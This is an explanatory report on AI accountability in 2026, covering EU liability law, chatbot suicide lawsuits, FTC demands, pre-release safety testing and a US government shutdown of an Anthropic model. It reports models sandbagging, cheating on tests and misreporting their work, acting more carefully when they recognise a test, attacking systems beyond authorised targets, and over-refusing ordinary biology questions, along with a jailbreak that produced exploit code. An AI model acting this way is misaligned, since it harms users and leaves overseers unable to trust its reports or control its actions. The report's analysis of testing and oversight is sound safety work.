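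The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is closer to the early-warning rules for cars. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, though it largely leaves out services that run only online. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

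Reports go to national cybersecurity response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a single platform. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but they don't have to publish the full reports, since details of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers. The Act would arguably cover an outage like CrowdStrike's, because an incident can qualify by threatening the availability of important functions. The final report must describe the likely cause, so announcing a fix isn't enough. The Act's security requirements for products apply only from December 2027, so the EU began collecting reports before enforcing most of the standards.

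### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU is also removing some of the obstacles to suing. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or online. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business. Manufacturers can't use contracts to avoid liability, and they remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control.

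Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work at all. If an AI agent destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company could not claim for destroyed customer records. Delta could not have used the directive either, so the directive does little to address the economic loss problem.

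In many European countries, people suing a company have much weaker rights to its internal documents than Americans do. The directive also lets claimants ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant material if they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court limits the order to what is necessary and protects trade secrets.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume that a product was defective if:

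- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. This could matter a great deal in chatbot cases, where the claimant would otherwise have to explain why a model produced a particular answer, which even its makers often can't do.

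A company can still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The public will not automatically see what companies disclose. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, but if a claim settles early, the evidence may stay private. Because the rules apply only to new products, those judgments are probably years away.

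### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts are already deciding whether a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, but Conway was not prepared to accept at that stage that it was speech.

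Garcia's complaint made some of her son's conversations public, which let outsiders see how the chatbot had responded to him. But in September 2025 she told a Senate subcommittee that she had not been allowed to see his final messages because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on private terms. The settlement meant that no executive would have to testify at a trial about what the company knew of the danger to children. Conway's ruling remains useful to later plaintiffs, but it decided only what Garcia could try to prove, not whether the design contributed to her son's death.

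Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Van der Merwe and colleagues had pointed out that damages can't exceed what a company can pay. American bankruptcy law also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, which can delay access to its documents.

Forty-two state attorneys general objected to including users' chats in the sale of Character.AI, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. User data would move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Excluding children's chats protects their privacy, but those chats are also the best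 evidence of how the service treated them, and nobody will be able to study that properly if the company deletes them.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims included defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*.

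The complaint quoted many of the conversations and alleged that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company's software detected the danger while the chatbot kept talking to him. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It filed the full transcripts under seal. Both figures could be accurate, and outsiders would need the whole record to judge whether the help outweighed the harm.

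On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of short exchanges could miss this problem. No court had ordered OpenAI to reveal it, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit and the press coverage contributed to the disclosure. The company introduced parental controls the following month.

More families then sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged ChatGPT had reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Coordination lets the families share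 discovery, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), so lawyers can look for patterns across cases instead of requesting the same files separately.

The group had grown to 33 cases by late 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families reply that ChatGPT's design was defective because OpenAI chose to make it emotionally intimate at the expense of safety.

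One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. Lebanese security forces examined the boy's devices, and the family waited three months for information. The family's evidence so far comes mainly from Mathias's records. Discovery could show what OpenAI's systems detected at the time and whether its staff knew of similar cases.

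However many documents the families obtain, 33 lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT makes a suicidal person worse. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1.2 \text{ million people a week}.$$

Many of these users would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some. The figure gives the exposure count missing from the lawsuits, but it comes from OpenAI, and only OpenAI has access to all the conversations. The lawsuits can show what happened to particular people after the conversation ended, which such totals leave out.

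Some plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against others. A widow alleges that it helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also relied on the First Amendment, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Tort law usually excludes liability for harm the defendant could not have foreseen, so plaintiffs in such cases have a strong reason to look for internal warnings, and companies may become reluctant to put warnings in writing.

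Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as false claims of safety. A state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about the risk, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

The states also allege in their suits that "rogue" AI agents have committed computer crimes or acted deceptively against their users' wishes, and Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. These claims rely partly on OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Discovery could now show whether OpenAI's disclosure was complete.

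### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for an injured person to sue. It began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*).

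On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, of more than 50 pages. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios. The FTC could compare incident records with marketing to check whether the companies promised more safety than their own evidence supported. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

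On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not identify them, Curi (2026) reported in a later *Scoop*. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC can ask about failures that few people could sue over because nobody was hurt, including incidents during testing. It can also ask about more than one family's lawyers need to prove. But federal law keeps most material from such investigations confidential unless the agency uses it in a case. The FTC may soon know much more than the public about how often these companies' agents misbehave, and if it closes the inquiry without suing, the documents and testimony may never become public.

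## Safety tests before release: what they show about AI agents

The FTC's demands may show how AI agents misbehaved, but only after it has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic also test for dangerous behaviour before they release a model and publish the results in a safety report called a system card, which can exceed 200 pages. The companies choose most of the tests themselves, and outside testers may have less than three weeks to do their work.

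### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three dangerous abilities against two thresholds, High and Critical. The abilities are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up the development of better AI. According to Mowshowitz's detailed review of the report, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for weapons and self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model, OpenAI explained that a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

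GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether a model follows its instructions and stays within its limits, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. A user might think a job was finished when the agent had run into a problem it couldn't fix. Early versions were also easier to trick into giving harmful help, and OpenAI partly corrected this.

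Some of the tests were small. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. The test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model could not have memorised unpublished results, but with so few of them, a modest difference between two models could easily be chance. In another test, the outside firm Sequitur Research asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

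SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how fast outside testers have to work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. On difficult virology questions, the model scored about 61 percent and human experts scored 21.6 percent. The model scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on those questions but did worse than it on molecular biology.

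OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks, and separate filters block any request the model doesn't refuse. The most important finding was that, with the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of such requests in a test where earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The filters blocked every request throughout, so without the fix the public would have had one layer of protection instead of two.

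### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

The virology questions test capability, which is what a model can do when someone asks. Testers often remove the safeguards for such tests to find the most the model could achieve. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being asked. To test it, researchers give an agent a task and watch whether it breaks a rule or causes damage along the way.

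A single success in a safety test is enough to show that a model has a capability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, built an imitation company network called Zero Energy without planting any weaknesses in it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of whether models could break in on their own, with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs also show that the model breaks in reliably, because a model that failed more than 22 percent of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of a perfect record. The result doesn't show what the public can do with the safeguards on, or whether an agent given an ordinary task, such as tidying up files,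 would attack a network.

A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret. The testers may have allowed too little time or supplied poor tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to.

Propensity depends heavily on the situation, as two tests of GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model's release in September 2026, describes a test that set models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI also gave GPT-6 Astra cybersecurity exercises before its release and watched for attacks outside the exercise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain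 attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or suppliers that the target relies on.)

OpenAI found that the new model was much better than the older one, while AISI found that it was worse. Both results can be correct because the scenarios differed. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, and a company that works hard to prevent a repeat of one incident may do well on a test modelled on it without fixing related behaviour. A customer who read only the announcement would have been far too confident in the new model.

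### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Showing that a model rarely does something takes far more runs than showing that it can. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs without doing any harm. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful runs is below

$$\frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

with 95% confidence. If customers then start 10 million runs a day, the test is consistent with anything from no harmful runs to

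$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 3{,}000 \text{ a day}.$$

Getting that limit down to one a day would take 30 million clean runs.

Rates in this range do occur. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model worked around safeguards or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent, 10,000 independent trials would have a 37 percent chance of producing no cases. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, with no aim of its own, so most were probably harmless. The true rate could be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases.

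### When a model recognises the test

Test runs can be a poor guide to real use if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better. This ability is called evaluation awareness. Researchers can look for signs of it in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out an answer. They can also examine activity inside the model, since it may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

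Anthropic used the second method on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026 along with Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. An investigator reviewed the model's internal activity during each simulated conversation, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

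*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, which is different from Fable 5.2 hiding its usual behaviour from testers.

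Fable 5.2 also cheated less often on a wider set of such traps, in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. In some of the runs where it cheated, Fable 5.2 claimed to use different numbers from the ones in its code. Its explanations seemed honest, so these cases at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader. When peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring, it exploited the flaw. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, but is better at avoiding obvious traps.

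How much evaluation awareness weakens a clean test record depends on how common it is. Take the worst case, in which a model always behaves perfectly when it recognises a test, so that only the other runs provide any information. If *a* is the share of tests it recognises, the limit becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

If the model recognises 43 percent of tests (*a* = 0.43), 5,700 of 10,000 clean runs still count, and the limit rises from 3,000 to about 5,300 harmful runs a day. If it recognises 99 percent, only 100 runs count and the limit is 300,000 a day. Recognition at today's measured levels would therefore weaken such tests without making them useless, but the limit rises very quickly as recognition approaches 100 percent. The measured levels may also be too low, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own safety assessment.

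GPT-6.2 Astra likewise showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra. Developers may find the trend hard to reverse. In an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers removed examples showing this awareness from part of a model's training material, but it still rose during training.

The effect can also run the other way. An agent that believes a network is imaginary may attack it more freely than it would attack a real company, so AISI's exercises could overstate the danger. Nobody can adjust the results for this effect without knowing its direction.

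### Why agents behave differently in teams

Many clean runs can also mislead if the trials aren't independent. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated substantially in only two environments. A tester who happened to leave those two out could have run the others thousands of times and found very little.

Agents also affect one another. Companies usually test a model's behaviour with a single agent and a single user, but customers can use several agents on one project. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent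 of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

Nobody could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of

$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = \$1{,}445.$$

Agents that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 of the sepsis patients, so at least half of the patients would die. The task therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

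Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models they tried, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs, which meant about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

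If nine agents each had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal fault, they would all miss it only once in 512 times. The real teams did worse than one agent because of what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had one part of the program to write, so agents were less likely to check how the whole program treated patients. Agents that did notice a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Keeping to their assigned tasks left nobody looking after the patients, though it is often sensible, since an agent that interferes with everything around it can also cause harm.

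Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. This brought safety back to the level of single agents across the models.

All five models came from Anthropic, and Srinivasan and colleagues designed the tasks to force a conflict, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about everyday work. More worrying, the gap was unpredictable. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on one task and the smallest on another. A company therefore can't test a single agent and then adjust the result by a fixed amount to predict how a team of agents will behave.

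### Realistic tests can cause real harm

Letting agents use real websites and computers can make tests more convincing, but an agent that misbehaves can then harm people who never agreed to take part. By September 2026, agents had attacked real systems during several cybersecurity tests.

AISI avoided this risk with GPT-6 Astra by using Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole exercise. The computers the agent attacked existed only as text, so it couldn't damage anything. Such simulations are the safest kind of test, but they may also be the easiest for an agent to recognise, because a language model imitating a computer can make mistakes that a real computer would not.

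OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks its own staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and looked for serious misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are less likely than invented traps to look like a test, so this comparison is among the better evidence that the newer model behaves better in ordinary work. But the tasks came from one company, whose programmers probably make different requests from the general public. Even if none of the 54,000 runs had produced a warning, the rate of harmful runs could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 by the rule of three, or about 560 a day at 10 million runs a day.

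Anthropic could not run a fully realistic test involving biological weapons, so it gave participants 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on two substitute problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 people on the first problem and 14 of the 16 on the second said they could not have finished in time without the model. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

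The participants' opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group working without the model. Someone also has to judge how much success with a harmless virus reveals about a dangerous one. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's next danger threshold, but doubted that this method would give warning of a model that does cross it.

### The case for testing anyway

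Defenders of these tests can accept most of the criticism and still point out that, for some dangers, no other evidence is available. Car regulators could learn about GM's ignition switch from crashes that killed people, but no responsible government would wait for an engineered epidemic to find out whether a model can help start one. Testing a model's capabilities with its safeguards off provides some of that information without harming anyone. Testers also need only a few successes to show that a danger exists.

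Tests also find faults that developers can fix before release, whereas lawsuits and recalls prompted by injuries come too late to protect the people who were injured. SecureBio's first findings, for example, led to a new version of GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week, before the public had used the model.

Publishing the results also creates a record to compare with later events. Bresalier's placebo trial could contradict Merck's reassurances about Vioxx partly because Merck had made them publicly. If GPT-6 Astra goes beyond its authorised targets in real use, anyone can compare that with the 0 percent in OpenAI's announcement. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic had published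 its earlier estimate.

Six days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the section on the limits of its tests. OpenAI now warns there that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is fair, but it appears in a long technical document, while the announcement calls GPT-6 Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned" model.

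The record also depends on which tests companies allow. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house and did not give AISI access before the release, although AISI had tested Mythos 5. AISI later tested Mythos 5.2. Its exercises with GPT-6 Astra gave the public a reason to doubt the perfect score from OpenAI's own testing, but AISI could run them before the release only because OpenAI gave it access.

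## Government review before release: the US order of June 2026 and Claude Fable 5

Like AISI, the US government officially needs a company's consent to test a model before release. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch them off worldwide.

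### What the order asks for

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) is mainly about cyberattacks. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency that protects civilian government networks 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is classified and measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. Officials use it to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models". The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

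Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The company and the government can also jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If the public gets the model later than the partners do, officials could have longer to study it.

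The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it gives officials no power to stop a company that skips the review.

The benchmark also measures only what a model can do in cyberspace. It isn't designed to show whether an agent tends to attack systems that nobody asked it to attack. AISI found that tendency in GPT-6 Astra by watching it during an exercise.

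### How the plan shrank

White House adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested a much stricter approach, requiring companies to prove a model safe before release, as drug makers do. By May the administration had instead drafted an order. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

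Accounts of that draft differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes its 90 days of testing as mandatory. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the draft and the signed order, the cut from 90 days to 30. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also calls the two nearly identical. Testing under the draft was therefore probably voluntary too, and the administration had dropped compulsory proof of safety before May 21.

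A 90-day review would have been long for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of the first model would still have been going on when the second was ready.

The government was already testing AI models before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with those three companies on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release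 access to AI models*. Companies also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards.

### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still reach only harmless material.

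The US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably turn up.

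At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

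Anthropic apparently had a chance to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the government acted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to do so.

A report by researchers at Amazon alarmed officials. The researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight that it names, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code.

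This was a sensible test, because a jailbreak matters mainly if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. If Anthropic's results are right, this one gave them very little. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its most important product was off the market, and the government published no analysis of its own.

The earlier testers may have missed something, or they may have found similar tricks and thought them minor, as Anthropic did. A few days of wider use produced a finding that changed the government's mind, which thousands of hours of organised testing had not done.

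### The return of Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that it blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, without saying how many cases it had tried. An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting through and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 would be

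$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The danger is smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic found that the rare answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might detect someone making hundreds of attempts. The new classifier also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after Fable's return that it refused basic biology questions too.

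Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw the letter that lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also publicly promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

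Officials could learn a good deal from the promised reports of malicious activity, since these cover what people do with the models after release. But the published terms don't require either side to make the reports public.

OpenAI avoided a similar order by cooperating. On 26 June it said it had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

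In practice, the review was not fully voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the pathway in Trump's order, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result de facto licensing with requirements that nobody knows, including the administration. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, also describes a licensing regime that officials deny is one. Both are right about the practical effect, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best model for more than two weeks is unlikely to refuse a request to delay its own.

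### What the public learned from the shutdown

Most of what people outside the government learned about the danger came from Anthropic. The company described the technique in general terms and said what the model produced and which other models could do the same. Lutnick's first letter gave no details, and Kessler told Congress only that the decision followed "our evaluation of the risks".

They learned even less about the government's tests. When committee members asked whether the export control bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old ones, it is unclear why the department it belongs to forced Fable off the market. CAISI may have reached this view only after 12 June, or other officials may have known something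 it didn't, but outsiders can't tell without a published evaluation. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that this kind of letter didn't require one.

The standard for Fable's return is just as uncertain. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded them. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the final letter cited Anthropic's promises to coordinate with the government as the basis for lifting the controls, while Anthropic's account gives more space to the new classifier. Other companies would need to know which mattered, because they could build a similar classifier, but better safeguards might not have been enough if the decision rested on the promises.

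Anthropic responded by proposing a standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would score low on the first of these if Anthropic's comparison was correct. Such scores would give officials and companies a shared way to argue about a finding, though a company should not be the only one scoring jailbreaks of its own model.

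### Where drug approval fits AI badly

Much of the criticism of the shutdown came from people who wanted clearer rules, and drug approval is the obvious model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how well that model would work for AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. These two powers reinforce each other because, as with Vioxx, the need for approval gives companies a reason to run the tests the way the regulator wants. Companies also expect to seek approval for later products, so they have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

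By this definition, the United States did not have approval regulation in June 2026. Testing under the order was voluntary, and nobody had a veto under it. The export controls worked as a veto, but there was no published test to pass. Anthropic had a strong incentive to satisfy officials, but no public rule specified what evidence would be enough.

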